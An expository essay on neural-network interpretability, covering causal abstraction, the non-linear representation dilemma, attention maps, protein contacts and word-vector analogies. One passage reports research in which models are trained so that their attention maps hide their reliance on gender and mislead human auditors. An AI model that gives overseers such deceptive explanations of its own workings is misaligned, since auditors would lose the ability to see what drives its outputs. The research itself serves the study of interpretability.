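Both models produce every picture with the same probability, so no number of disc pictures could distinguish between them. Yet neither number in the rotated model corresponds to size alone. Raising the first by one unit makes the disc 0.71 units larger and 0.71 units dimmer.

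Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that the trick also works for codes that don't follow a normal distribution. For any code of two or more numbers that vary independently and have a joint density, infinitely many invertible functions leave the code's distribution unchanged but make every new number depend on every old one. Rotation alone isn't always enough. If the codes filled a square evenly, for example, rotating them by 45 degrees would turn the square onto its corner and change the distribution. The construction therefore stretches each number until it follows a normal distribution, rotates, and then reverses the stretching. A decoder that undoes all these steps produces the same data as before.

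Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with methods that were supposed to give each factor of variation its own axis. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem limits what training on unlabelled data can guarantee, but people can still find out what each number does in a particular decoder. With the rotated model, they can raise one number and watch the disc grow and dim. They can't infer from the quality of the pictures, however, that one of the axes must stand for size. How well people cope with such mixed axes is an empirical question.

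Other work avoids the theorem by making further assumptions. In 1994, before the theorem was published, Pierre Comon showed that if the decoder is linear and at most one of the independent factors follows a normal distribution, the data determine the axes, apart from their order, direction and scale. For non-linear decoders, Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) assumed that researchers also observe a variable such as time or a class label, and that each factor's distribution shifts with it in sufficiently varied ways.

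Another option is to train on pairs of pictures that differ in only some of their factors, as Locatello and different co-authors did in 2020. In the table, going from an average disc to a larger one changes one number in the original model but both numbers in the rotated one. Training that favours codes in which few numbers change will therefore select the original.

These assumptions about how the data arose can be false. Even when they hold, the mathematics at best separates the axes. Someone still has to look at the discs to learn that one axis is size and which end of it is "large".

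### Any algorithm fits any network

With a neural network, researchers can carry out the test that Chalmers wanted, because they can set any activation to any value and run the remaining layers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn his idea into a definition. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that for every intervention *i* that ω covers

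τ(network run under *i*) = algorithm run under ω(*i*)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

The running example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The player sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (P) and whether the right pair matches (Q), then checks whether P and Q are equal.

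To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher might run the network on an input in which both pairs match, so the right answer is "yes". She then replaces the part of the activation that supposedly carries P with the same part from a run on another input, whose left pair doesn't match. With this change to P, the algorithm answers "no". If the network also answers "no", the reading passes that trial. The reading's interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of trials it passes.

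Whether an algorithm fits a circuit depends on what counts as the part that carries a variable. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which one component works out P and another goes from all four objects to the final answer F in one step. No component works out Q separately. But Q is true exactly when P and F agree, so a reader can define Q as "P and F agree". The obvious algorithm then fits the circuit under every intervention, although few people would say that the circuit checks the right-hand pair of objects. Some of these interventions are odd, since making Q true requires the experimenter to replace the whole function that computes F with one that copies P.

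Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. They consider alignment maps, which are invertible functions that re-express each layer's activation in new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of the new coordinates to the variables of the algorithm and swaps those between runs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
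- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is wide and deep enough to fit the algorithm, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task aligns perfectly with the network, provided that the alignment map can be any invertible function.

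The perfect score comes from a map that is in effect a giant lookup table already containing the algorithm's answers. A countable set of inputs produces only a countable set of activations, which is a vanishingly small part of the continuous space they lie in. The map can therefore give each activation new coordinates, any one of which identifies the input, so every variable of every algorithm can be read from every coordinate. Swapping a coordinate between two runs then creates a combination that never occurs naturally, so the map can send it to an unused activation from which the network gives the output the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused activations, because uncountably many lead to each output.

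Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test whether the kind described in the existence proof could be found in practice. Their main test used the puzzle about pairs and a small network with three layers. With linear maps, the obvious algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which suggests that P and Q are present early on and are then combined into the answer. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random constants.

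The next experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. Of the models tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, ever learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size.

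The theorem doesn't cover these cases, since a random model doesn't solve the task. The map probably solved it. A random model's activations still differ from sentence to sentence, so they contain the order of the names. The researchers trained the map on the algorithm's answers, and it could learn to extract the order and write back an activation that leads to the right name. If so, the score measures what the map and the model can do together and can't be credited to the model alone.

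The search failed for one algorithm, which copies the first object of the puzzle and leaves all the comparisons to the end. Its score stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing. With 1,000 training examples, the map could fit more than 99 per cent of them, but with 1.28 million it never fit more than 55 per cent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map with too little capacity. Geiger and colleagues call the difficulty of finding such maps a striking feature of the experiments, which is fair for this algorithm but not for the others.

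Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof "a form of extreme overfitting". The trained maps can't be pure lookup tables, because the researchers scored them on held-out examples. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from the training sentences. A map that picks out where a model records the order of names should work for any names. The trained maps had apparently learned something narrower, which carried over to new sentences but depended on the names seen in training.

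### What could justify restricting the map?

If researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space, the theorem no longer applies. A reading can then fail, so its success is informative. But a linear map misses anything the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who restrict the maps assume in advance how the network encodes information, while those who don't have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had already debated how powerful a probe should be for much the same reasons.

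Researchers disagree about how much a linear map would miss. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store the sequence by using a vector's direction for each symbol and its size for the symbol's position. No linear map separates symbol from position. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable with a causal role that large pretrained language models encode non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, as a non-linear example. Geiger and colleagues count that circle as a linear feature with more than one dimension, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as linear.

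One argument for linear maps is that the rest of the network can easily use whatever is linearly available, since an attention head, for example, starts by multiplying activations by matrices. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the network also contains non-linear steps, so it could use other codes.

The largest Pythia model in the experiments began to learn the name task at about training step 3,000. The best linear map's score rose along with the model's own and came close to perfect only at the end of training, whereas a sufficiently complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues find it plausible that the linear map was picking up what the model had learned, but they admit that they can't formalize this intuition. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even these may learn part of the task.

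Geiger and colleagues look to prediction for a reason to prefer one map over another. They accept that an outlandish map is as good as any other for controlling one system on a fixed set of inputs, because it correctly answers every question about what would have happened if a variable had been different. But people usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by working out P and Q and comparing them. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to solve it with arrows too. A map that fits only the original inputs gives no reason to expect this.

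Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then used those variables to predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can determine whether a price lies between two others might be given the same question in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues add that simple algorithms are generally good candidates, since a learner that must handle new cases tends to find compact solutions.

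This seems the best available reason, because a map can fail the test, as the Pythia maps did on new names. Linearity on its own would be much like a convention among researchers, whereas a record of correct predictions is evidence about the network. But that evidence supports only the particular map that made the predictions, not linear maps as a class, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task. Linearity also doesn't always narrow the choice enough, since the 45-degree rotation that mixed size with brightness is itself linear.

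### Measuring ambiguity

If the number of fitting readings varies from code to code, it should be possible to measure it. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposes a measure that is meant to do without an external decoder. The motive comes from theories of consciousness. A computer file can be a picture or a piece of music depending on the program that opens it, but a brain state of seeing a red square can't equally well be one of seeing a green triangle. Lässig suggests that relations within the system fix the content, and defines

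ambiguity = H(I | R)

where R is the representation and I ranges over its possible interpretations. This is the remaining uncertainty from Harding's information criterion, applied to interpretations. If ten of them stay equally likely, the ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If only one is possible, it is zero.

The experiments used small networks that classify handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each of the ten digits. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to identify each one's digit from the connections alone. For each network, he made a ten-by-ten table showing how similar the incoming weights were for every pair of output neurons. He averaged the tables from five networks with known labels to make a reference. For each of ten test networks, he tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the output neurons and kept the one whose table was closest to the reference.

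This identified every digit correctly for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. It got 38 per cent right for networks with standard training and 12 per cent for untrained ones, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. The two kinds of trained network recognised digits about equally well, so a network can perform well even when the relations among its output neurons are ambiguous to a reader.

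Accuracy also depends on the number of neurons. With only two, the method did no better than chance, because swapping the two neurons doesn't change the similarity between them. With more neurons there are more relations to match, and accuracy relative to chance rose steadily up to ten neurons.

Lässig also tested the input neurons, each of which receives one pixel. A trained decoder used the similarities among these neurons' connections to estimate each pixel's distance from the centre of the image. It explained 84 per cent of the variance for standard networks and 70 per cent for those with dropout, whereas for digits the networks with dropout had given the better result. Distance from the centre doesn't fully specify a pixel's position, since a pixel on the left edge and one on the right can be equally far from the centre.

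These scores give only an upper bound on the ambiguity. An accuracy of 38 per cent implies that at most about 2.9 of the 3.32 bits remain, and a better method might lower that figure. A trained decoder reached only 75 per cent on the dropout networks for which matching reached 100. That perfect score comes from just ten test networks.

The larger question is whether the method works without an external decoder. Lässig concedes that the experiments measure H(I | R, C), where C is context the reader has in advance: that the network classifies digits and that the neurons are its outputs. He replies that some of this context can be recovered from the output weights, which a classifier could use to distinguish dropout networks trained on digits from those trained on items of clothing with 99.8 per cent accuracy. He also rejects the objection that the reference is a decoder, arguing that it reveals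 structure instead of imposing it and that it also works for networks with different hidden layers.

That answer makes the reference more like a litmus chart than a file format, but a litmus chart is still a decoding key. If someone had swapped the labels "3" and "7" in all five reference networks, the method would have matched the test networks just as closely but labeled every 3 as a 7. The relations among the neurons determine which neuron in one network corresponds to which in another, but the names of the digits came from the five networks whose labels Lässig already knew.

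## Attention maps: experiments that change the weights

Attention weights were first used for translation, where anyone who knows both languages can check them by judging which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Most later uses of attention maps lacked such a check, and in 2019 researchers began to test the maps by changing the weights.

### Attention as word alignment

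Older translation programs relied on word alignment, matching each word of a sentence with its counterpart in a translation. The first neural translators dropped this step. An encoder network compressed the source sentence into one vector, and a decoder network wrote the translation from it. This worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector for each source word and had the decoder compute a new mixture of these vectors for every word it wrote. They interpreted source word *j*'s share of the mixture for target word *i* as the probability that word *i* is a translation of word *j*. According to Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, their paper uses the word "attention" three times and "alignment" more than twenty.

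Bahdanau and colleagues supported this reading with heatmaps for four sentences, which they judged by eye. In one, the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses the word order, and the weights followed the reversal. In another, it translated "the man" as "l'homme", and the weights for "l'" covered both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. But Li points out that in the same heatmap, "said" is linked nearly as strongly to the French full stop as to "dit".

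Later researchers scored the weights against alignments that people had made by hand. The usual measure is the alignment error rate. In its simple form, if a program proposes ten links, the annotators have ten, and seven coincide, the rate is 1 − (7 + 7)/(10 + 10), or 30 per cent. Li collects results for a standard set of 500 German and English sentence pairs:

| How the researchers obtained the alignment | Error rate (%) |
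|---|---|
| Largest attention weight, recurrent network (2015) | 34.0 |
| Average weights in the best layer of a transformer (2019) | 32.6 |
| Weight multiplied by the size of the vector it applies to (2020) | 25.0 |
| Average weights at the step when the decoder takes a word in (2020) | 17.9 |
| Remove each source word and measure the effect (2019) | 42.8 |
| GIZA++, a statistical program from 2003 | 18.7 |

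The attention weights contain alignments, but the result depends heavily on which weights one reads and at which step. Alignments read from attention did not beat those produced by a 2003 program until 2020.

The removal method comes closest to testing what the model relied on, but it agrees least with the human alignments. The two can differ because annotators mark which words correspond in meaning, while a translation model may also need other words to get the grammar right. Ghader and Monz found in 2017 that attention matched human alignments better for nouns than for verbs, although their model translated verbs more accurately on average. So agreement with human alignments can show that the weights are a good guide to corresponding words, but not that they reveal what the model used.

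The same heatmaps soon appeared in work on classifiers, which give a whole text a single label that doesn't correspond to any particular word. In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues took the attention weight on words such as "she" as evidence of gender bias in models that guess a person's occupation, although nobody had a list of the words these models actually relied on.

### Changing the weights after training

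Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the assumption that words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. They trained models to classify film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital notes, to answer questions about a passage, and to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their models first ran a recurrent network over the text in both directions, so the vector at each word also contained information about the words around it. A single attention step then mixed these vectors, and an output layer produced the prediction. For comparison, they also trained a simpler model that processed each word separately before the mixing.

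They compared the attention weights with two standard measures of a word's importance. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out is the change in the output from deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Where the table gives a range, the figures differed between the two classes.

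| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Gradient, simple model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A value of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither importance measure is the ground truth, and that the many irrelevant words in a long text may add noise. But the same noise would affect the simple model, whose weights agree with the gradient much better. On nearly every task, the two importance measures also agreed with each other more closely than attention agreed with either.

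They then replaced the attention weights in each trained model and left the rest of the model unchanged. First they shuffled the weights for each text a hundred times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts a few words had most of the weight, yet shuffling made little difference. Next they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one hostile film review, the original map highlights "waste". The search found a map that highlights "was" instead, and the model still gave the review a firmly negative score of 0.01. For many other texts, the search also found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount.

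The clearest exception was diabetes. When the notes described a patient with the disease, changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few informative words decide such cases. They attribute the general pattern to the recurrent network, which can spread the information in "waste" to the positions around it, so a mixture that gives little weight to "waste" itself still leads to the same prediction.

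### Training models with different weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the experiments with replaced weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights independently of those parameters. They had also searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single model would produce all those maps. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and the model reduces their vectors to a single number, so it is hardly surprising that some other mixture gives the same number.

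Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore proposed tests that keep the model intact, and ran them on six of the classification tasks. In the simplest, they trained a model whose attention weights are always equal. On the diabetes notes its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.706, against 0.775 with ordinary attention. On business and world news it was 0.960 against 0.964, and on hockey and baseball 0.934 against 0.942. They dropped these last two tasks because shuffling the weights can't show much about attention where attention barely improves the score. Hockey and baseball had also given the lowest correlations in the earlier study, so part of the most striking evidence against attention came from a task poorly suited to testing it.

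They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. The maps stayed similar for short film reviews but varied a good deal for notes on patients without diabetes, so it is less surprising that a search can find a different map. But if equally good models give different maps for the same note, no single map shows which words in the note matter for the diagnosis, even though each map might still be right about its own model.

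For the main test they trained a rival model on the whole dataset, with the objective of minimising

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. Such rivals exist. On IMDb, one had clearly different maps and an F1 score of 0.906, while the original had 0.902. But their maps were less extreme than those from the search on single texts. For a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", the earlier search had put all the weight on one word, while the rival model still divided it among several.

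Finally, they asked whether the weights would be useful to another network. This diagnostic network processes each word without seeing its neighbours, then combines the results with weights that the researchers supply. Its F1 scores were as follows:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
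| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than those the diagnostic network learned for itself, so they aren't arbitrary. They contain information about which words matter for the task. The rival's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. (Anemia is an outlier, perhaps because most of its examples belong to one class and a handful of words give the answer away.)

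However, the rival model whose weights scored 0.700 on IMDb in the diagnostic scored 0.905 when run intact. It classified reviews as well as the original did, even though its map pointed to words that are of little use on their own. It must have drawn on information from other words, probably through its recurrent network. The diagnostic therefore supports the information claim for ordinary attention weights, but it can't establish the use claim because it tests the weights in a different network from the one that produced them.

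Jain and Wallace reject the premise that a word with a high weight is responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject two other premises, that weights can be tested apart from the model that computes them and that an explanation is worthless if another would do as well. They accept that someone who wants the one faithful explanation can fairly demand uniqueness, and say their own rival models should worry such a person. The two papers therefore disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest, and a high weight in a recurrent classifier isn't enough evidence that the model relied on the word.

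### Maps that mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants the attention map to hide a model's reliance on features such as gender. Their main example was a classifier that decides from a short biography whether the person is a physician or a surgeon. Gender helps to predict the answer in its training data. They penalised the model during training for putting attention on words such as "she" and "Mr". The weight on these words fell almost to nothing, but the model still used gender and was about as accurate as before.

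It could do so in two ways. A recurrent model moved the information to neighbouring positions before the attention step. A model that couldn't do this made the vectors of the gendered words much longer, so that a tiny weight times a long vector still gave a sizeable contribution. "Terribly" outweighed "dull" in the film review in the same way.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students. The students thought gender had influenced most of the predictions when they saw ordinary maps, but none when they saw manipulated ones. They trusted the manipulated maps only slightly less. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, and whether honest maps help their users is a separate question. But the models produced these maps themselves, so the complaint about detached weights doesn't apply here. An auditor who sees no weight on "she" can't conclude that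 the model ignores gender without also knowing how the developer trained it.

The method even worked on translation. When the researchers moved most of the weight away from the aligned words, the translations got somewhat worse but were still better than those of a model with equal weights. Training usually produces weights that resemble an alignment, but the task doesn't require them to.

### Attention sinks

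Attention weight can fall on unexpected tokens even when nobody has manipulated the model. Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied a translation transformer in 2021 and found that many of its alignment errors involved the full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. Li describes the typical case, in which the model is halfway through a phrase like "ladies and gentlemen" and the next word follows from the words already written, so the source sentence adds little. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conjecture that the model puts unneeded weight on these closing tokens.

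Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when the head has little to add. Suppose a head in a language model gives the first token a score of 5 and each of ten other tokens a score of 0. The first token then receives 148.4/158.4, or 94 per cent of the weight. If its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the position it is updating, even though the first token would look all-important in a heatmap. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and in large language models it is often the first token of the text.

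Hiding the sink makes the map more misleading. Without the first token, the other ten weights of 0.6 per cent each would rescale to 10 per cent, and an idle head would seem to spread its attention evenly over the text. Multiplying each weight by the size of the vector it applies to works better, as in the method that reached 25.0 per cent in the alignment table. A sink with a tiny vector then gets a low score despite its high weight.

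### Why a head attends where it does

In a large transformer, knowing that a head attended to a word often explains very little. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier method could show only that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally" in the first sentence. They wanted to know why it attended to that word.

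Their method expands the attention score, which is a product of two activations. Once a sparse autoencoder has split each activation into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ (strength of query feature *i*) × (strength of key feature *j*) × (fit between *i* and *j* in this head) + remainder

The remainder covers constant terms and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features raised or lowered the score.

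In the example, "Sally" receives a high score partly because its position carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, and the relevant heads attend to that feature from the second "Aunt". The feature is there because an earlier head carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature from the key side of the relevant heads and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. An experimenter who disabled only one head and saw no effect might therefore wrongly conclude that the head had done nothing.

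In another of their cases, the model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the color fits the fruit, and another group does so when it doesn't. A map averaged over all heads could show a dark cell for "banana" with either question, even though the attention supports opposite answers. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side, attention moved from the first group to the second and the answer changed from yes to no.

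*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the words alone don't explain the attention. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in the same model attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The text had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written a Zambia feature into the activation at "a". The later head, which tends to connect places that don't belong together, was responding to Ivory Coast and Zambia.

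Luger and colleagues tested this reading by changing the country in the text. With "Zambia" in place of "Ivory Coast", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. For the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. A broader test used 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country when one of them is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The researchers say they only partly understand the head, because many of the ordinary texts on which it is active don't clearly fit the pattern.

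Explanations based on examples can also miss a limit on what a head does. Another head links the two tokens of a year that the model has split, such as "1" and "776". From the examples, the head appeared to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried all the years in a fixed sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The same head also links the parts of long words, and one line break to another, so no single label would describe it.

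This work comes closer to the use claim than the experiments of 2019 did, because the researchers predict what a specific change inside the model will do and then make the change. But the cases are few, and Anthropic's researchers chose them from one of the company's own older models. The expansion explains each score separately, but a weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. The interpretation now also depends on the feature labels, which need their own evidence. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space where queries and keys interact into small subspaces that people can interpret. A high score arises when the query and the key align within one of these subspaces.

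### A decoding key that works: protein contacts

Attention maps have been most informative in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a compact shape. Residues far apart on the chain can end up touching, and biologists can infer a lot about the shape from a list of these contacts. For decades they inferred the contacts from large sets of related sequences, because when two residues touch, a mutation in one tends to occur with a matching change in the other.

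Protein language models train on sequences alone, with no spatial information, typically by predicting hidden residues. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) compared the attention maps of five such models with known contacts between residues and found that some heads in the deepest layers matched them closely. It suggests that this is because the residues that touch a hidden one help predict it.

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, turned this observation into a decoding key. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that residues *i* and *j* touch from the attention between them:

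p(contact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σ βₕ aₕ(i, j)))

Here aₕ(i, j) is the attention between the two residues in head *h*, and βₕ is the importance the regression gives to that head. Before the regression, the attention from *i* to *j* and from *j* to *i* are combined, because a contact has no direction. A correction then subtracts the attention expected from how much each residue attracts overall, so that a residue that attracts attention from everywhere doesn't appear to be in contact with everything. A penalty on the size of the β's sets most of them to zero, leaving a short list of heads to examine.

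As a made-up example, suppose β₀ is −4 and only two heads have nonzero β's, 30 and 10. A pair with adjusted attention of 0.2 in the first head and 0.1 in the second scores −4 + 6 + 1 = 3, which is a probability of 95 per cent. A pair with 0.01 and 0.02 scores −3.5, or 3 per cent.

According to *A Protein Structure Prediction Approach Leveraging Transformer and CNN Integration* (2024), Rao and colleagues fitted the regression on only 20 proteins, used another 20 for validation, and tested it on 14,842. Their predictions with the best model, ESM-1b, were more accurate than those of Gremlin, an established program that works from related sequences, both for residues near each other on the chain and for those far apart.

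Twenty proteins is more data than it sounds, since a chain of 200 residues has 19,900 pairs. But the regression receives only attention weights and never the sequence, and it has just one coefficient per head. It could hardly have learned how proteins fold from so little, so the information must already have been in the weights. (Probes with more freedom need control tasks to rule this out.)

Inferring protein structure from attention weights works where inferring the model's reliance from them failed, mainly because the predictions are about proteins rather than the model. Laboratories determine the shapes of proteins by X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy, so anyone can check the predictions. Researchers now use the regression routinely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) again fits it on 20 chains, all of them non-viral,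 and draws on matched sets of 1,403 viral and 1,403 non-viral proteins.

There is some evidence that the models also use this information. A rival method, the categorical Jacobian, replaces each residue in turn with each of the 19 other amino acids and records how the model's predictions change elsewhere. A chain of 200 residues requires 3,800 altered sequences. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) concludes that this method largely reconstructs what the attention maps show after a single run. Since the Jacobian measures how one residue affects the prediction of another, its agreement with the maps suggests that attention to contacts affects the output, although a direct test would require changing the attention itself.

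The same work also found that earlier scores were too high. When it excluded test proteins that might overlap with the training data, the accuracy of both methods fell by 30 to 36 percentage points, though some of the fall may be because the new test proteins were also harder. Both methods failed on two models that read the chain in only one direction, but these came from a single family. The heads that track contacts are concentrated in some models and scattered in others, even within one family, so a list of heads fitted to one model can't simply be reused for another.

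## Embeddings and activations: trained probes as decoding keys

Rao and colleagues predicted protein contacts from attention by fitting a regression on proteins of known shape. People often read embeddings without this kind of step. They list a word's nearest neighbours, do arithmetic with word vectors or look at a scatter plot, and none of this seems to need a decoding key. For activations, they usually train a probe, which is plainly a decoding key because it takes in numbers and returns "noun" or "not a noun".

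### Nearest neighbours and word arithmetic

Software usually compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every angle unchanged, so someone who looks only at an embedding's nearest neighbours doesn't need to know what any axis stands for. The rotation that mixed size with brightness in the pictures of discs would leave each picture's neighbours the same.

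The reader has to know what kind of similarity the angles between vectors reflect. Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns a word's vector by predicting the words in a window around it. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, compared a window of two words on either side with a window of ten. Vectors from the narrow window were more accurate on problems about verb endings (70 per cent against 44), while those from the wide window were more accurate at matching American cities to their states (68 per cent against 42).

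The problems were analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The standard method subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman", and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The famous answer is "queen". *Abelian Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the usual procedure also excludes the three input words as answers.

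This last rule matters a great deal. If all vectors have length one, ranking the candidates by cosine similarity is the same as ranking them by

score(x) = sim(x, king) − sim(x, man) + sim(x, woman)

With some made-up similarities, the scores are:

| Candidate | Similarity to "king" | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| queen | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
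| woman | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

"King" ranks first because it is perfectly similar to itself. Once the rule removes it, "queen" ranks first. But if "queen" is also the nearest neighbour of "king", it would have ranked first even without "man" and "woman".

Linzen found that without the rule excluding the input words, the method returned the third word of the problem ("king" in this example) 93 per cent of the time. With the rule, it solved 60 per cent of the problems on one set of vectors, while taking the nearest neighbour of the third word solved 24 per cent. For plurals, the nearest neighbour was right 70 per cent of the time, and even subtracting the difference between "bananas" and "banana" instead of adding it gave the right plural 45 per cent of the time. Linzen grants that a person would also rule out the input words, but a rule built into the procedure isn't evidence about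 how the vectors are arranged.

The difference vectors do contribute something, since 60 per cent is well above 24. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that the differences for two pairs in the same relation are usually too dissimilar for the arithmetic to work as claimed, and that adding a difference to the third word's vector moves it away from every word in the vocabulary. It grants that the vectors may still contain regularities that this test measures badly. Comparing the differences directly, over many pairs, is therefore a better way to check for a "gender direction".

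### Which distances a scatter plot preserves

A page has two dimensions and an embedding may have thousands, so a scatter plot of embeddings distorts the distances between them. In nine dimensions, ten points can all be the same distance from each other, but on a page at most three can. What a reader can infer from the plot depends on which distances the software is designed to preserve.

The oldest common method, principal component analysis, keeps the two directions in which the points spread out most and drops the others. Dropping directions never increases the distance between two points, so dots that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full space. But dots that nearly touch in the plot may be far apart in a dropped direction.

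The advice is almost the reverse for t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. The software turns the distances between points into probabilities that one point is another's neighbour. It adjusts the range for each point so that all of them have about the same effective number of neighbours. This number, called the perplexity, is often set between 5 and 50. The software then moves the dots on the page until their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. The penalty is large for placing original neighbours far apart and small for placing distant points at the wrong distance.

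In a t-SNE plot, a reader can take a tight group of dots as probable neighbours, ideally after checking a few pairs in the full space. The gap between two groups is much less informative. A group that takes up more of the page needn't be more varied, because t-SNE adjusts the neighbourhood range for each point, which evens out differences in density. The axes have no meaning, since rotating the plot doesn't change the distances. The groups themselves can also be spurious. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson showed that a low perplexity produces clumps from random noise.

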